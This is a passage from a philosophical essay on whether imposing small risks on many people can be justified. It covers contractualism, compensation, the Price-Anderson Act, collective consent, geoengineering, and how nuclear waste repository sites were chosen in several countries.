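Only ex post contractualists can readily tell the two versions apart, and they find the one that might kill everybody easier to justify than the one that would probably kill one or two people. It is unclear whether they must forbid even the latter. Endörfer treats a death as foreseeable when each of *n* people faces a risk of about 1 in *n*, and restates this as a near certainty of at least one death. The town meets the first description but not the second, because its chance of at least one death is 63 percent. If ten such towns adopted the chemical, the chance of at least one death would rise to about 99.995 percent. The answer therefore depends on whether the principle covers one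 town or many, although each resident's own risk is the same either way.

Steuwer shows why the problem is not only where to set a threshold. We can rank the residents from worst off to best off in each possible outcome. If the risks are independent, whoever ranks worst off has a 63 percent chance of being dead, and whoever ranks second worst off has a 26 percent chance. If the risks are correlated, the chance is one in a million at every rank, because the residents all live or die together. The strongest complaint is therefore more than 600,000 times as strong when the risks are independent.

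Ex post contractualists could treat the two versions alike by adding up the million tiny complaints against the contaminated batch. But then it is hard to see why they should not also add up the viewers' complaints in the case of Jones. They might answer that even a tiny risk of death differs in kind from annoyance. Steuwer finds this implausible, because sparing a million people the annoyance of missing part of a match seems more important than sparing one person a 1 in 40 million risk of death.

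In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) argues that ex post contractualists should stop trying to treat equal expected losses equally. Suppose someone must either fire a revolver at a person, with one bullet in its six chambers, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person. Both options have the same expected number of deaths. Zameska would destroy the box, because only firing the revolver is certain to involve a person who is owed a justification.

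The same reasoning seems to favour destroying the box even if it has a one-in-six chance of holding a hundred people. Zameska acknowledges this and attributes it to the fact that contractualism generally does not add up different people's claims. The distinction also does not explain why a contaminated batch might be worse than scattered reactions, since every resident of the town certainly exists in both versions.

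If the contaminated batch is worse, the reason may be that everyone's death also ends the town's families, institutions and traditions, and leaves nobody to mourn or to learn from the mistake. That may not be any individual's complaint, because each victim loses one life in either case. Someone who adds up benefits and harms can include these losses. Contractualists find this harder, because Scanlon does not let people reject a principle for impersonal reasons.

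### Victims of bad luck and victims already doomed

The source of the uncertainty may matter too. Suppose the chemical kills only people with a rare gene, and the town knows that exactly one resident has it but can't find out who. As far as anyone can tell, each resident still has a one-in-a-million chance of death. Frick would treat this much like a random reaction. Steuwer would not, because the chemical is certain to kill one particular resident, who has a full complaint even though nobody can identify them. If the reaction were truly random, no particular resident's death would be settled when the town made its decision, so on Steuwer's view the town could discount everyone's complaint.

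Rüger uses a hostage case to argue that not knowing who the victim is should make no difference. A villain holds 26 people in separate glass boxes, one of which is made of ordinary glass. The villain will either fire at that box, killing the person inside, or fire at the other 25, leaving each of those hostages with scars that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If everyone can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists would save her.

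Now suppose the boxes are opaque. If the villain fires at the ordinary box, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of losing all 10 units of well-being, an expected loss of about 0.38 units. If he fires at the others, each hostage has a 25 in 26 chance of losing half a unit, an expected loss of about 0.48 units. On Frick's view, the villain should therefore kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should justify killing that person.

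This is a strong objection to Frick, but Steuwer can avoid it, since the person in the ordinary box is already doomed. However, Steuwer's view requires real chance in the world, not just ignorance. Rüger doubts that such chances exist and thinks a moral theory is less attractive if it needs them. If every fatal reaction has a hidden cause, as Perry supposed in discussing toxic air, then all the victims were doomed from the start.

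Suikkanen tries to combine the two approaches by letting people object both to the harm they suffer and to the risk they lived under. A child who dies from Frick's riskier vaccine has the worse injury, but all the children given the safer vaccine lived with a certainty of paralysis. If that prospect counts heavily enough, the riskier vaccine is preferable even on an ex post view. However, the proposal can support different answers depending on how much weight a risk receives compared with a death, and someone still has to choose that weight.

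### Paying the victims

Compensation could help ex post contractualists escape gridlock. Endörfer supposes that ten million people who don't fly live under flight paths, and that each has a one-in-a-million lifetime chance of being hit by debris. About ten of them will be injured, including Jeb, the Amish farmer, who loses an arm. An airline could pay each victim $500,000, which Endörfer stipulates would fully make up for the injury, or it could pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and nothing more.

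Nozick compared similar schemes partly by their cost. Endörfer asks whether contractualists can explain why Jeb should get $500,000 after losing his arm in an accident, rather than a small payment beforehand. Before the accident, a one-in-a-million chance of $500,000 is worth 50 cents, so a resident who is indifferent to risk has no reason to prefer a scheme that promises $500,000 to anyone injured over one that pays each resident 50 cents up front. The same resident would give up that promise for a dollar in hand. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell Jeb, after the accident, that he is owed nothing more because he was paid a dollar beforehand.

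An ex ante contractualist might answer that most people dislike such gambles and would want the insurance. Endörfer replies that a large enough advance payment, perhaps $10,000 each, would change their minds. For ten million people that would cost $100 billion, compared with about $5 million for the ten expected victims. Endörfer points out that contractualists cannot object to the total if many people each pay a small share. Accepting the total is consistent with contractualism, but it shows that refusing to add up individual costs can be expensive.

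On the ex post view, full compensation removes most of Jeb's complaint. The heaviest remaining burden would then fall on people who lost air travel under a ban, so the flights may continue. Endörfer does not think compensation excuses every risk. Someone who loads five bullets into a six-chambered revolver and fires it at a stranger's legs acts wrongly, even if they pay for the injury in full.

The condition fails if the victim dies, because nothing can compensate a person for their own death. Endörfer would then allow the activity if banning it would cause more harms of similar gravity. For example, a town may let ambulances run red lights if this kills one person and saves two. But Endörfer would not allow foreseeable deaths for the sake of minor conveniences, and accepts that airlines should perhaps route flights away from homes. By that standard, a week without stomach illness could not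 justify a foreseeable death from the town's water.

Compensation also fails if the payer runs out of money, which depends heavily on whether the risks are correlated. Suppose the water company keeps $50 million to pay $10 million to the family of each person it kills. If the risks are independent, the chance of more than five deaths is about 1 in 1,700, so the fund would almost always be enough. If a contaminated batch killed everyone, the company would owe $10 trillion, and most of the families would be dead too. Requiring a credible promise to pay therefore distinguishes the two versions of the example, even though each person's prospects are the same in both.

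### The Price-Anderson Act

The United States faced this problem with nuclear power. In 1957 private insurers would provide only about $60 million of cover for a reactor accident, and companies were reluctant to build reactors without more protection. In the Price-Anderson Act, Congress added $500 million of public money and capped total liability at $560 million. A study for the Atomic Energy Commission that year estimated that a worst-case accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. The $560 million would have covered 8 percent of the property damage, even if none of it went to the injured or the families of the dead.

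Congress has since raised the limit many times. Operators now carry $500 million of private insurance for each large reactor site, and after a major accident all of them must contribute to a common fund, for a total of about $16 billion. This money goes to people only after an accident harms them, unlike the payments that governments offer communities to host nuclear facilities. If claims exceed the limit, the Act commits Congress to consider further relief but does not guarantee a particular sum.

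The best defence of the cap is that victims might receive less from a bankrupt operator with unlimited liability than from the Act's fund. When the Supreme Court upheld the Act in 1978, in *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group*, it observed that a company with unlimited liability might still be unable to pay. The shared fund also gives operators a financial interest in each other's safety.

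This justifies the fund better than the cap. Congress could have required the same insurance and contributions while leaving operators liable for the rest, up to the value of everything they own. With the cap, a reactor's owners can keep the profits from a plant whose worst accident would cost far more than they would ever have to pay. Unless Congress voted more money, the people living nearby would bear the remaining losses.

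## Can a whole population consent to a risk?

A fund may pay the victims of a reactor accident even if they never agreed to the reactor. Their agreement would give the decision a different justification, and the usual model for such agreement comes from medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains that medical ethics shifted during the twentieth century from trusting the doctor's judgement to putting patients in charge of their own care. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi medical experiments, required voluntary consent for research on people.

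Consent of this kind changes what the surgeon may do, as well as showing that an operation is a good idea. MacLean (2012) observes in *Informed Consent and the Construction of Values* that it separates life-saving surgery from assault with a deadly weapon. *Consent and Normativity* reports near-universal agreement that valid consent can make an impermissible act permissible. If the 10,000 neighbours of the chemical plant could consent as a patient does, the manager's lack of standing would no longer be a problem.

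### The veto dilemma

Hansson doubts that informed consent can work for engineering projects. A patient can stop an operation by refusing it, and if each of a plant's 10,000 neighbours had the same power, any one of them could stop the plant. Even if each neighbour were 99.9 percent likely to agree, independently of the rest, the chance that all 10,000 would agree would be only about 1 in 22,000. Someone who doesn't mind the gas might also refuse in order to make the owner pay for their consent.

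But if the manager may go ahead despite refusals, the neighbours who refused are like a patient whose surgeon operates because the rest of the ward voted for it. Voting may be a sensible way to run a town, but the people who are outvoted have not given informed consent.

The trouble with a universal veto resembles the paralysis problem, for which Steigleder cites a 1985 essay by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler on the role of consent in making risky activity legitimate. Individual consent works best when anyone who refuses can stay out of the activity, as an operator can by turning down a job at the plant.

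Many activities affect everyone in an area, including people who object. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out in *Public health* that a whole area either gets fluoride in its water or doesn't, so residents can't choose individually. The council does not think this always rules out adding something to the water. Letting one person veto an activity can also endanger others. If a chemical plant is a region's only source of chlorine, a neighbour who blocks it exposes everyone else to disease from untreated water, and they have not agreed to that risk either.

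Hansson also objects that planners often can't say exactly who belongs to the affected group. More importantly, asking for consent means asking people to accept or reject a finished proposal, when the neighbours might have suggested another site or a process that stores no gas. He thinks informed consent may still suit a company's dealings with individual customers and employees.

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, argues that people disagree much more about the purpose of new technologies than about the purpose of medical treatment. Asveld's reason is that most patients already share the doctor's aim, so a medical consent procedure need not discuss it. Opponents of 3G phone antennas, by contrast, said that the existing network was good enough and that the new one would provide only luxuries. Risk estimates for technologies also tend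 to be less certain than those for drugs, which go through controlled trials. Asveld therefore recommends a procedure that is fuller than the medical one but gives each individual less power to decide the outcome.

The philosopher Jukka Varelius replies that the veto objection does not defeat collective consent. He argues that some collective decisions can allow vetoes, and that in the rest each person's power should depend on what they have at stake. Landowners should not be able to block the use of land that means nothing to them if other people need it to survive. At the plant, a family beside the tank would have more say than a family across town.

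This prevents a trivial interest from blocking a large benefit, but someone has to measure the stakes, and neighbours will disagree about how to compare a small chance of death with a job. Weighting also makes no difference when everyone has the same thing at stake, as when a risk threatens every life in a country equally. Varelius's proposal then either gives everyone a veto or amounts to an ordinary vote.

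### Staying put and using the product

Companies that can't collect signatures often rely on tacit consent, which they infer from residents who stay near the plant or customers who buy its products. Conduct can express consent, as when a patient silently rolls up a sleeve for an injection. But the patient could easily have refused, and the nurse would have stopped. A family that can't sell its house can't refuse the risk so easily, and other families may not know about the gas.

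Courts face a similar problem with assumption of risk, a doctrine that can prevent people from suing over a danger they knowingly accepted. Simons (2002), in *Reflections on Assumption of Risk*, takes the doctrine's basis in consent seriously, but distinguishes knowingly facing a risk from preferring it to the safer option. A tenant who climbs an unlit staircase may know it is dangerous and still wish the landlord had installed a light. The plant's neighbours are in the same position if the owner could have built a safer plant and never offered to.

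Buying a product shows even less about whether third parties consent to its risks. People who go to a crowded bar during an epidemic may accept the chance of infection for themselves, but they can't accept it for the grandparents they visit the next day. The same problem weakens the claim that people consent to the dangers of AI by using AI products.

### Wages and house prices

Economists can put a price on some of these choices. Suppose workers accept an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of death for an extra $1,000 a year. Dividing the extra pay by the extra risk gives $10 million per death, and an official could use that figure to decide how much safety a whole town should get. If houses by the plant sell for $20,000 less than identical houses elsewhere, that discount also looks like the price at which people accept the gas.

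Both figures come from real decisions that people made with their own money. But the workers who took the dangerous jobs were probably those who minded the danger least or needed the money most, so their price may be too low for everyone else. Steigleder discusses a worker who accepts dangerous chemicals because no other job would support his family. The choice may be rational, but Steigleder denies that it entitles the employer to expose him, especially if better protection would be easy. A patient who agrees to risky surgery may be just as desperate, but the surgeon did not cause the illness, whereas the employer controls the working conditions.

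The house discount has a different flaw. It benefits people who buy after the plant arrives, while a family that already owned its house loses $20,000 and bears the risk until it moves, without having agreed to either. House prices also show what people would pay to avoid a danger only if some houses lie outside it, so they cannot show this for a danger that covers the planet.

### What reasonable people would accept

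MacLean (1982), in *Risk and Consent*, holds that actual consent is impossible to obtain for centralized decisions that affect many people. He still considers consent the most promising way to justify such decisions, so he turns to other kinds of consent, including what a reasonable person would agree to. He describes three models of consent and finds that the ones that better justify a decision are also more controversial.

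Hypothetical consent is most convincing when the person can't answer. Doctors operate on an unconscious accident patient because the patient would almost certainly want to live, but they stop relying on that assumption when the patient wakes up. The plant's neighbours can answer, so a manager who appeals to what they would say has either chosen not to ask them or disliked their answer.

Hypothetical consent, like real consent, takes account of each person's reasons, but the person never actually agrees to anything. In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, Wong therefore questions where hypothetical consent gets its authority. If it comes from the values that would lead people to agree, an official could appeal to those values directly and leave consent out. Even a sound argument about what the neighbours would accept doesn't give the manager standing to decide for them.

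### Majority vote

A majority vote at least gives people a say, and it can stop a project that most of them oppose. But if the project is approved, residents who voted no live with the same gas as those who voted yes. In *Liberalism, Altruism and Group Consent*, Grill (2009) asks when we may treat a group with dissenters as if it had consented, and warns against confusing this kind of consent with a democratic vote. Several liberal philosophers have argued that fluoridating water is not paternalistic when it serves a majority who want it. Grill objects that the dissenters still lose an option against their will.

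Requiring a larger majority helps, but it also matters why people vote yes. Grill imagines a group of 24 people who face a local ban on gambling. Twenty are addicts who support the ban for their own sake, two rarely gamble and support it for the addicts' sake, and two love gambling and oppose it. Suppose a group consents only if at least 70 percent of its members agree out of self-interest. This group consents, because 83 percent do. If five more people join who rarely gamble and support the ban for the addicts' sake, that share falls to 69 percent and the group no longer consents, even though opposition has not grown. Counting every supporter equally would avoid this result, but then a million people with little to lose could vote to remove an option that matters to a few.

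Grill concludes that any sound rule must consider people's motives and what they gain or lose. The same is true of votes on dangerous plants. Suppose 9,000 residents live upwind of the tank and enjoy lower taxes because of the plant, while 1,000 live downwind. A 90 percent vote in favour might mean only that the residents upwind have accepted the danger on behalf of those downwind. Deciding who can vote is therefore part of the decision, as it is when communities vote on whether to take nuclear waste.

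### Elected representatives

Green (2023), in *Should AI Require Societal Informed Consent?*, notes that the buyer of a self-driving car signs consent forms, but the bystanders it might hit do not. Sending a detailed form to everyone in the United States would be impractical, so Green suggests that elected officials, who are supposed to protect the public's well-being, could consent on the public's behalf. Representatives have time to study a risk, they can demand changes before agreeing to it, and voters can remove them.

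However, voters choose representatives on many issues at once. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *Medical vs. Democratic Consent* (2011) points out that voters very rarely get a separate choice on a particular policy, such as immigration or drugs. A politician who won on a promise to cut taxes may later vote on a chemical plant that nobody mentioned during the campaign. Legislatures also leave many safety decisions to regulatory agencies, and MacLean (1986), in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis*, asks how those agencies can justify their decisions by the consent of the governed. Each delegation makes it harder to trace the final decision to anything residents agreed to.

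A panel of ordinary citizens might stay closer to the public. *From Clicks to Consensus* (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) proposes "consent assemblies" to decide whether companies may collect people's data. Organizers would select members at random so that the panel resembles the population. The members would hear from different sides, deliberate, and decide whether to consent and on what conditions. They could understand a risk much better than most voters do, but the rest of the population would not have chosen them and couldn't vote them out. For everyone else, the panel's agreement is closer to well-informed hypothetical consent than to actual consent.

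### People abroad, children and future generations

Even a perfect national vote would leave out many of the people whom a global risk could kill. A unanimous vote in the United States, for example, would exclude about 96 percent of the world's population, although people abroad can understand and refuse a risk as well as anyone else. International votes or treaties could partly solve this, since these people already exist and their governments can negotiate for them. But some governments aren't accountable to their citizens, so a treaty may be even further from consent than a national vote.

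A country that votes on a risk includes children, and the youngest can't understand the risk. The usual solution is to ask their parents. Under California's privacy law, as Kyi and colleagues describe it, companies need a parent's consent to collect data about a child under 13, while those between 13 and 16 must consent for themselves. Parents hold this authority for the child's benefit. They may approve a dangerous operation that the child needs, but it is much less clear that they may risk the child's life for a cheaper product. When a risk covers a whole town, even parents who vote against it can't keep their own child out of it. Children can object once they grow up, if the decision can still be changed.

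People who don't yet exist can't be represented in the same way, because nobody knows who they will be or what they will want. Large decisions also affect which people are born, by changing where future parents live and when they meet. Someone who owes their existence to a risky policy can't easily claim they would have been better off without it.

Shrader-Frechette argues that American plans for the permanent burial of nuclear waste ignore the right of future generations to free informed consent. Gunderson (2008) argues in *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons* that appeals to such consent are confused, and that informed consent gives no reason to restrict genetic changes that descendants would inherit. He is right that nobody can obtain consent from people who don't exist. But the present generation can still leave them the knowledge and means to choose differently, and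 Shrader-Frechette's objection is more workable as a demand that it do so. Meeting that demand wouldn't address human extinction, because no later generation would exist to choose.

### Consent to changing the climate

Geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate to counter climate change, combines all of these problems. One proposal is to release sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. Clark (2023) contrasts its cost with the trillions of dollars a year that a global transition to renewable energy would require. But the particles would do nothing about ocean acidification, and their effects might differ between regions.

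Wong's 2016 article is the fullest treatment of consent to a technology on this scale. He starts from the Oxford Principles, a set of rules for governing geoengineering. Under these rules, researchers should notify and consult the people their work affects and, ideally, obtain their prior informed consent. The rules draw on the all-affected principle, the idea that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Since everyone depends on the climate, the principle covers the whole world and later generations.

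Wong then examines three kinds of consent. Explicit consent would require asking billions of people, including some who have not been born yet. Nobody understands the technology well enough to inform them fully, and people could not opt out of some versions of it.

Under implied consent, in Wong's sense, people count as accepting geoengineering if they already accept another technology with a similar level of risk. This assumes that experts can measure both risks on one scale, although geoengineering involves deep uncertainty. It also assumes that people's values stay the same over time, and that they apply the same values when shopping as when judging public policy. Even if these assumptions held, the experts who knew the scale could decide for everyone else.

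Hypothetical consent would require an account of what reasonable people want. But geoengineering could change what counts as a good life and a good society, and reasonable people disagree deeply about both.

Some critics argue that releasing sulphates would be undemocratic because people could neither opt out nor directly control the programme. Wong calls this an unwarranted leap because the critics assume that legitimacy requires explicit consent. He traces that assumption to participatory democracy, the view that decisions are legitimate when everyone subject to them can take part in deliberation. Supporters of representative democracy may think that hypothetical consent to the institutions is enough. Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer, for example, argue that decisions on geoengineering are legitimate if they come from legitimate institutions that represent everyone affected and respect their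 moral rights.

Wong ends by describing two ways to choose between the kinds of consent, without endorsing either. The first is to start with a theory of democracy and work out which kind of consent it requires. This gives a clear answer, but people around the world don't share a theory of democracy. The second is to choose the kind of consent that suits the particular technology and the political beliefs of the people affected. This is more flexible, but gives no clear answer when those people disagree. Wong also leaves open whether consent is necessary or sufficient to justify geoengineering.

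He is right that the lack of an opt-out doesn't settle the question, since people can't opt out of most laws either. But he suggests that other kinds of consent may be preferable for sulphate particles partly because the particles would affect too many people to ask. That reasoning has the troubling consequence that the technologies that endanger the most people would face the weakest demand for consent. His flexible approach also repeats the veto dilemma at the stage of choosing how to decide, because people who disagree about a technology may disagree just as much about how to decide on it.

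### Four conditions for a collective decision

A collective decision can't give the manager everything that a patient's consent gives a surgeon. Residents who voted against the plant have not waived their rights, and they may still have a claim to compensation. But it can give a group some of the protection that consent gives a patient, and medical practice suggests what that requires. Kyi and colleagues draw on European privacy law and a World Economic Forum report for similar standards, under which consent should be informed, free, participatory and open to withdrawal.

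A vote to accept a risk means little if the dangers were hidden from voters, just as a patient's signature means little if the surgeon hid the dangers of an operation. Voters need to know how large the risk is, how uncertain the estimate is, who will benefit, and what the alternatives are. The company that wants approval should not be their only source, because it has a reason to leave out bad news. If experts don't know the odds, voters can at least learn that before they decide.

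A patient can also say no and avoid the operation. A town can't give every resident a veto, so a real option to refuse must mean that residents, or a body acting for them, can stop the plant or insist on changes. A hearing held after the owner has spent a billion dollars on construction gives them much less power to refuse. So does a choice between accepting the plant and losing the town's clean water, if the owner could supply the chlorine more safely. As Hansson argues, people need a part in shaping the alternatives. Otherwise the owner can make refusal unattractive by offering only one alternative.

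A patient who consents to surgery also bears its risk, but voters can approve a risk that falls mostly on others. In a town vote, upwind residents may outvote the people beside the tank, and in a national vote, most of the danger may lie abroad. Inclusion requires a process that reaches everyone exposed to the risk, even across a border, and gives the people in greatest danger enough weight that others can't always outvote them. Children and future generations need representatives with a duty to protect their interests, though these representatives can't consent for them.

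Finally, a patient can withdraw consent before the operation and refuse further treatment afterwards. A group has an even greater need to be able to reverse its decision, because its members change and some of them never agreed. A ten-year licence for the plant would let the losing side try again and give today's children a vote when they grow up. Reversal has to be possible in practice as well as in law. If governments released sulphates for decades and then stopped suddenly, the warming they had held back would return quickly, so a later generation might have the right to end the programme but no safe way to do it. If a leak could kill the whole town, residents need the power to refuse before the gas arrives, because nobody would be left to reconsider afterwards.

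## What happened when communities were asked to take nuclear waste?

Spent fuel from nuclear reactors stays dangerous for hundreds of thousands of years. Most countries that have it plan to bury it in a repository, a set of tunnels several hundred metres underground. People across the country have used the electricity, but any leak would reach the people who live near the repository. Some governments have picked a site and overruled the people who objected, while others have let a town, a tribe or a region refuse. Their experience is the best available test of whether a community can have a real option to refuse, and whether the other conditions for a collective decision can be met.

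### Yucca Mountain

The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 gave US states a limited veto over nuclear waste sites. Once the president recommended a site, the host state's governor or legislature had 60 days to object, and the objection stood unless a simple majority in both houses of Congress voted to override it. The Act also required the Department of Energy to compare several sites. By 1986 the department had narrowed the list to three: Yucca Mountain in Nevada, Hanford in Washington and Deaf Smith County in Texas.

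In December 1987 Congress stopped the comparison and told the department to study only Yucca Mountain, in a law Nevadans named the "Screw Nevada bill". There was a technical case for the choice, since the mountain is dry, remote and next to the old nuclear weapons test site, and studying three sites would have cost billions of dollars. But the Speaker of the House came from Texas and the majority leader from Washington, while Nevada had only four members of Congress and no nuclear power plants.

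President George W. Bush recommended the site in February 2002, and Nevada's governor, Kenny Guinn, objected in April. The House voted 306 to 117 to override the objection, and the Senate also voted to override it in July. The process followed the law, but the law let Congress decide whether Nevada's refusal would stand, and most members of Congress represented states that wanted the waste to go elsewhere.

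The Yucca Mountain nuclear waste project stopped after Harry Reid, a senator from Nevada, became Senate majority leader in 2007. The Obama administration moved to withdraw the licence application in 2010, and Congress then cut off the money. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, put the project's cost at about $15 billion. The federal government has also paid electricity companies more than $10 billion in damages, because it had promised to start collecting their spent fuel in 1998 and never did.

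Imposing a site need not always fail. Yucca Mountain might well have opened if one of Nevada's senators had not been the Senate majority leader. Staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear sites, later found that the design met most safety requirements, although the Department of Energy still lacked the land and water rights it needed. Nevada's legal right to object therefore gave it little protection compared with its luck in having such a powerful senator. A poorer or less well-connected state would have had the same legal right but less political influence.

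### Who may challenge a storage licence

States have even less control over private storage sites, where companies would keep spent fuel on the surface for some decades, because the state objection in the 1982 Act doesn't apply to them. In 2021 the commission licensed Interim Storage Partners to store spent fuel in Andrews County, Texas, for 40 years, days after Texas had banned such storage. Texas and a local landowner, Fasken Land and Minerals, sued, and an appeals court cancelled the licence.

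In June 2025 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to three in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas*. The majority held that only a party to the licensing proceeding may challenge the licence in this way. Texas had commented on a draft environmental study, which did not make it a party. Fasken had asked to become one, but the commission refused, and Fasken lost a separate appeal against that refusal. The majority did not decide whether the commission has the power to license such sites. The three dissenters would have heard the challenge and cancelled the licence.

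The ruling gives anyone who objects a strong reason to join the formal hearing early, because sending comments isn't enough. But even a party to the hearing can only argue that the commission broke the law, and can't simply refuse the waste. Axios' *Four states volunteer to host nuclear complexes including waste* (2026) reports that officials in Texas and New Mexico have objected to private storage in their states.

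### Finland and Sweden

Under Finland's Nuclear Energy Act of 1987, the government can approve a repository site in principle only if the host municipality's council agrees, and nobody can overrule the council. Posiva, a company that the reactor owners set up to bury their waste, studied four municipalities and in 1999 applied to build in Eurajoki, which already had two reactors. The council voted in favour by 20 to 7 in January 2000, without a referendum, and parliament ratified the government's approval the following year by 159 to 3. Posiva has since dug the tunnels, and in 2021 it became the first company in the world to apply for a licence to operate a repository for spent fuel.

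Eurajoki's council had an absolute veto, but it had to decide whether to use it before Posiva had dug into the rock at the site. A later council that disliked what the digging revealed could have objected but not stopped the project.

In Sweden the municipality decides much later. The waste company, SKB, started by looking for volunteers. Two northern municipalities without reactors, Storuman and Malå, voted no in referendums in 1995 and 1997, and SKB left. The two candidates remaining in the early 2000s, Oskarshamn and Östhammar, both had reactors. SKB chose Östhammar in 2009 and applied for permission in 2011. Östhammar's council did not vote until October 2020, when it approved the repository by 38 to 7. By then SKB had had to answer an environmental court's questions about whether the copper canisters might corrode. The government approved the repository in 2022, and construction began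 in January 2025.

Östhammar's councillors therefore knew far more than Eurajoki's did, but their veto was weaker. Swedish law lets the national government override a municipality's veto if a repository is of great national importance and no better site is available. The government never had to use that power. Local opinion seems to have stayed favourable. In a survey reported by SKB (2024), 8 out of 10 respondents in Östhammar had high confidence in the company. SKB commissioned the survey, so an independent one would be better evidence.

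### Canada

Canada's reactor owners fund the Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which in 2010 began inviting communities to come forward as possible hosts for nuclear waste, and twenty-two did. No law gives the communities a veto, but the organization promised not to build without a willing host. It treated a municipality and an Indigenous nation as separate hosts that would each have to agree.

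One of the volunteers was Ignace, a former mining town of about 1,200 people in north-western Ontario that has never had a reactor. In an April 2024 poll, 77 percent of those who voted were in favour, and the council declared the town willing in July. Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, a First Nation near the site, voted in November to let the project go on to the next stage, and the organization chose the site ten days later. The Nation stressed that it had agreed only to further study, not given final approval, and it will run its own approval process alongside the federal one.

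This is similar to how a patient can agree to tests before agreeing to surgery. But people still disagreed about who the hosts were. The site lies about 40 kilometres from Ignace, outside the town's boundaries. Eagle Lake First Nation, which regards the land as part of its territory, went to court because the organization had not treated it as a host.

### Switzerland removes a veto

Wolfenschiessen is a village in the small Swiss canton of Nidwalden. In the 1990s, the preferred site for low- and intermediate-level nuclear waste, which is less radioactive than spent fuel, was next to the village. *Ausgewählte Beiträge zur Schweizer Politik* (Berclaz, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024), a chronicle of Swiss politics, follows the case for seventeen years. In June 1994 the villagers accepted an agreement that would have paid the municipality 3.5 million Swiss francs a year for forty years. The canton's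 electricity company would have received free power worth about the same amount.

But digging required a concession from the canton, and the canton's voters refused it in June 1995, with 52.5 percent against. It was the canton's first vote by secret ballot instead of at an open-air assembly. Supporters said somebody had to solve a national problem. Opponents, including the neighbouring municipalities of Dallenwil and Engelberg, said the site had been chosen more for political than for geological reasons. *Swiss underground L/ILW repository at Wellenberg*, a paper from the Swiss waste agency, Nagra, reports that the federal government did not think political reasons should rule out a geologically suitable site.

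A study of the 1995 vote found that opposition would have been weaker if voters could have decided on the exploratory digging and the repository separately. The developers therefore asked only for a test tunnel. Nidwalden voters rejected that too in 2002, with 57.5 percent against. According to Nuclear Engineering International, however, voters in Wolfenschiessen itself were in favour.

Nagra's president then told Swissinfo that he hoped parliament would take the veto away from the cantons, and a law that came into force in 2005 did so. Nidwalden voted again in 2011, and nearly 80 percent opposed a repository, but this vote was only advisory. World Nuclear News' *Local voters in favour of new Swiss plant* notes that the last popular check is now a national referendum. In 2022 Nagra chose a different site, Nördlich Lägern, close to the German border, and applied for a licence in 2024. If the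 question goes to a referendum, people near the site will be a tiny share of the electorate, and people across the border will have no vote.

A refusal has had very different force from one country to another:

| Site | Who could refuse | When | Who could overrule a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yucca Mountain | Nevada's governor or legislature | After the president had chosen the site | Congress |
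| Eurajoki | The municipal council | Before digging at the site | Nobody |
| Östhammar | The municipal council | After years of expert review | The national government |
| Ignace area | The town and the First Nation, separately | Before the choice of site | Nobody, as long as the developer kept its promise |
| Wolfenschiessen | The canton's voters | Before digging at the site | Nobody, until the law changed |
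| Nördlich Lägern | Voters in the whole country | After parliament approves the site | Nobody |

### The Wolfenschiessen study

In 1993, a year before the village voted, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee arranged interviews with 305 of its residents. They reported the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). The interviewers first asked whether people would accept the repository if the Swiss parliament decided to build it in their community. Of those asked, 50.8 percent said they would, 44.9 percent were opposed, and the rest didn't care.

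The interviewers then asked the same people again, adding that parliament would compensate every resident each year. They offered 117 people $2,175, another 102 people $4,350, and the remaining 86 people $6,525. Acceptance fell to 24.6 percent, and the size of the offer made no significant difference. Everyone who refused then received a higher offer, of up to $8,700 a year, and only one person changed their mind.

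Standard economics predicts that adding money to an offer makes people more willing to accept it. Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that the money instead displaced another motive. In their account, some villagers were willing to take the waste out of civic duty, because it had to go somewhere and their mountain seemed suitable. Once they were offered payment, they saw it as trading their safety for money, which they were unwilling to do.

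Two other explanations fit the evidence poorly. People might have taken a large payment as a sign of great danger, but only about 6 percent of respondents saw a connection between the two. They might also have refused in the hope of getting more money, but only one person accepted the higher offer. A second survey, in six communities that were candidates for another repository, found a smaller fall, from 41 to about 27 percent.

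But the design has weaknesses. The question was hypothetical, and everyone heard the unpaid version first, so no group heard only the paid one. Someone who had just agreed for free may have felt that taking money a minute later would look greedy.

In the real vote, however, the villagers accepted the agreement, which included 3.5 million francs a year, or roughly 1,750 francs for each of about 2,000 residents. Nagra's paper records that 63 percent voted to host the company that would build the repository. The money would have gone to the municipality after negotiations that included the village, whereas the survey described payments to individuals under a decision made by parliament. The survey is good evidence that offering money can put people off, but weak evidence that a town will reject a repository because it comes with a payment. In *Nuclear Waste in My Backyard*, Bonev, Emmenegger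 and colleagues (2024) used a randomized choice experiment to test a local referendum combined with economic incentives, and concluded that the combination could overcome local opposition.

### Compensation or bribe?

In a related article, *The Old Lady Visits Your Backyard* (1996), Frey, Oberholzer-Gee and Reiner Eichenberger reported that 83 percent of those who rejected the money said they could not be bribed. "Bribe" is the right word if the payment is meant to make people stop asking whether the site is safe, or if the offer works only because the town is too poor to refuse.

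But paying nothing is hardly fairer, because everyone who used the electricity would get rid of the waste for free while the host carried the whole burden. Hansson holds that a risk should be part of a system that works to the exposed person's advantage, which seems to require a payment or something like it. A village that refuses money on principle also still has to fund services such as its school.

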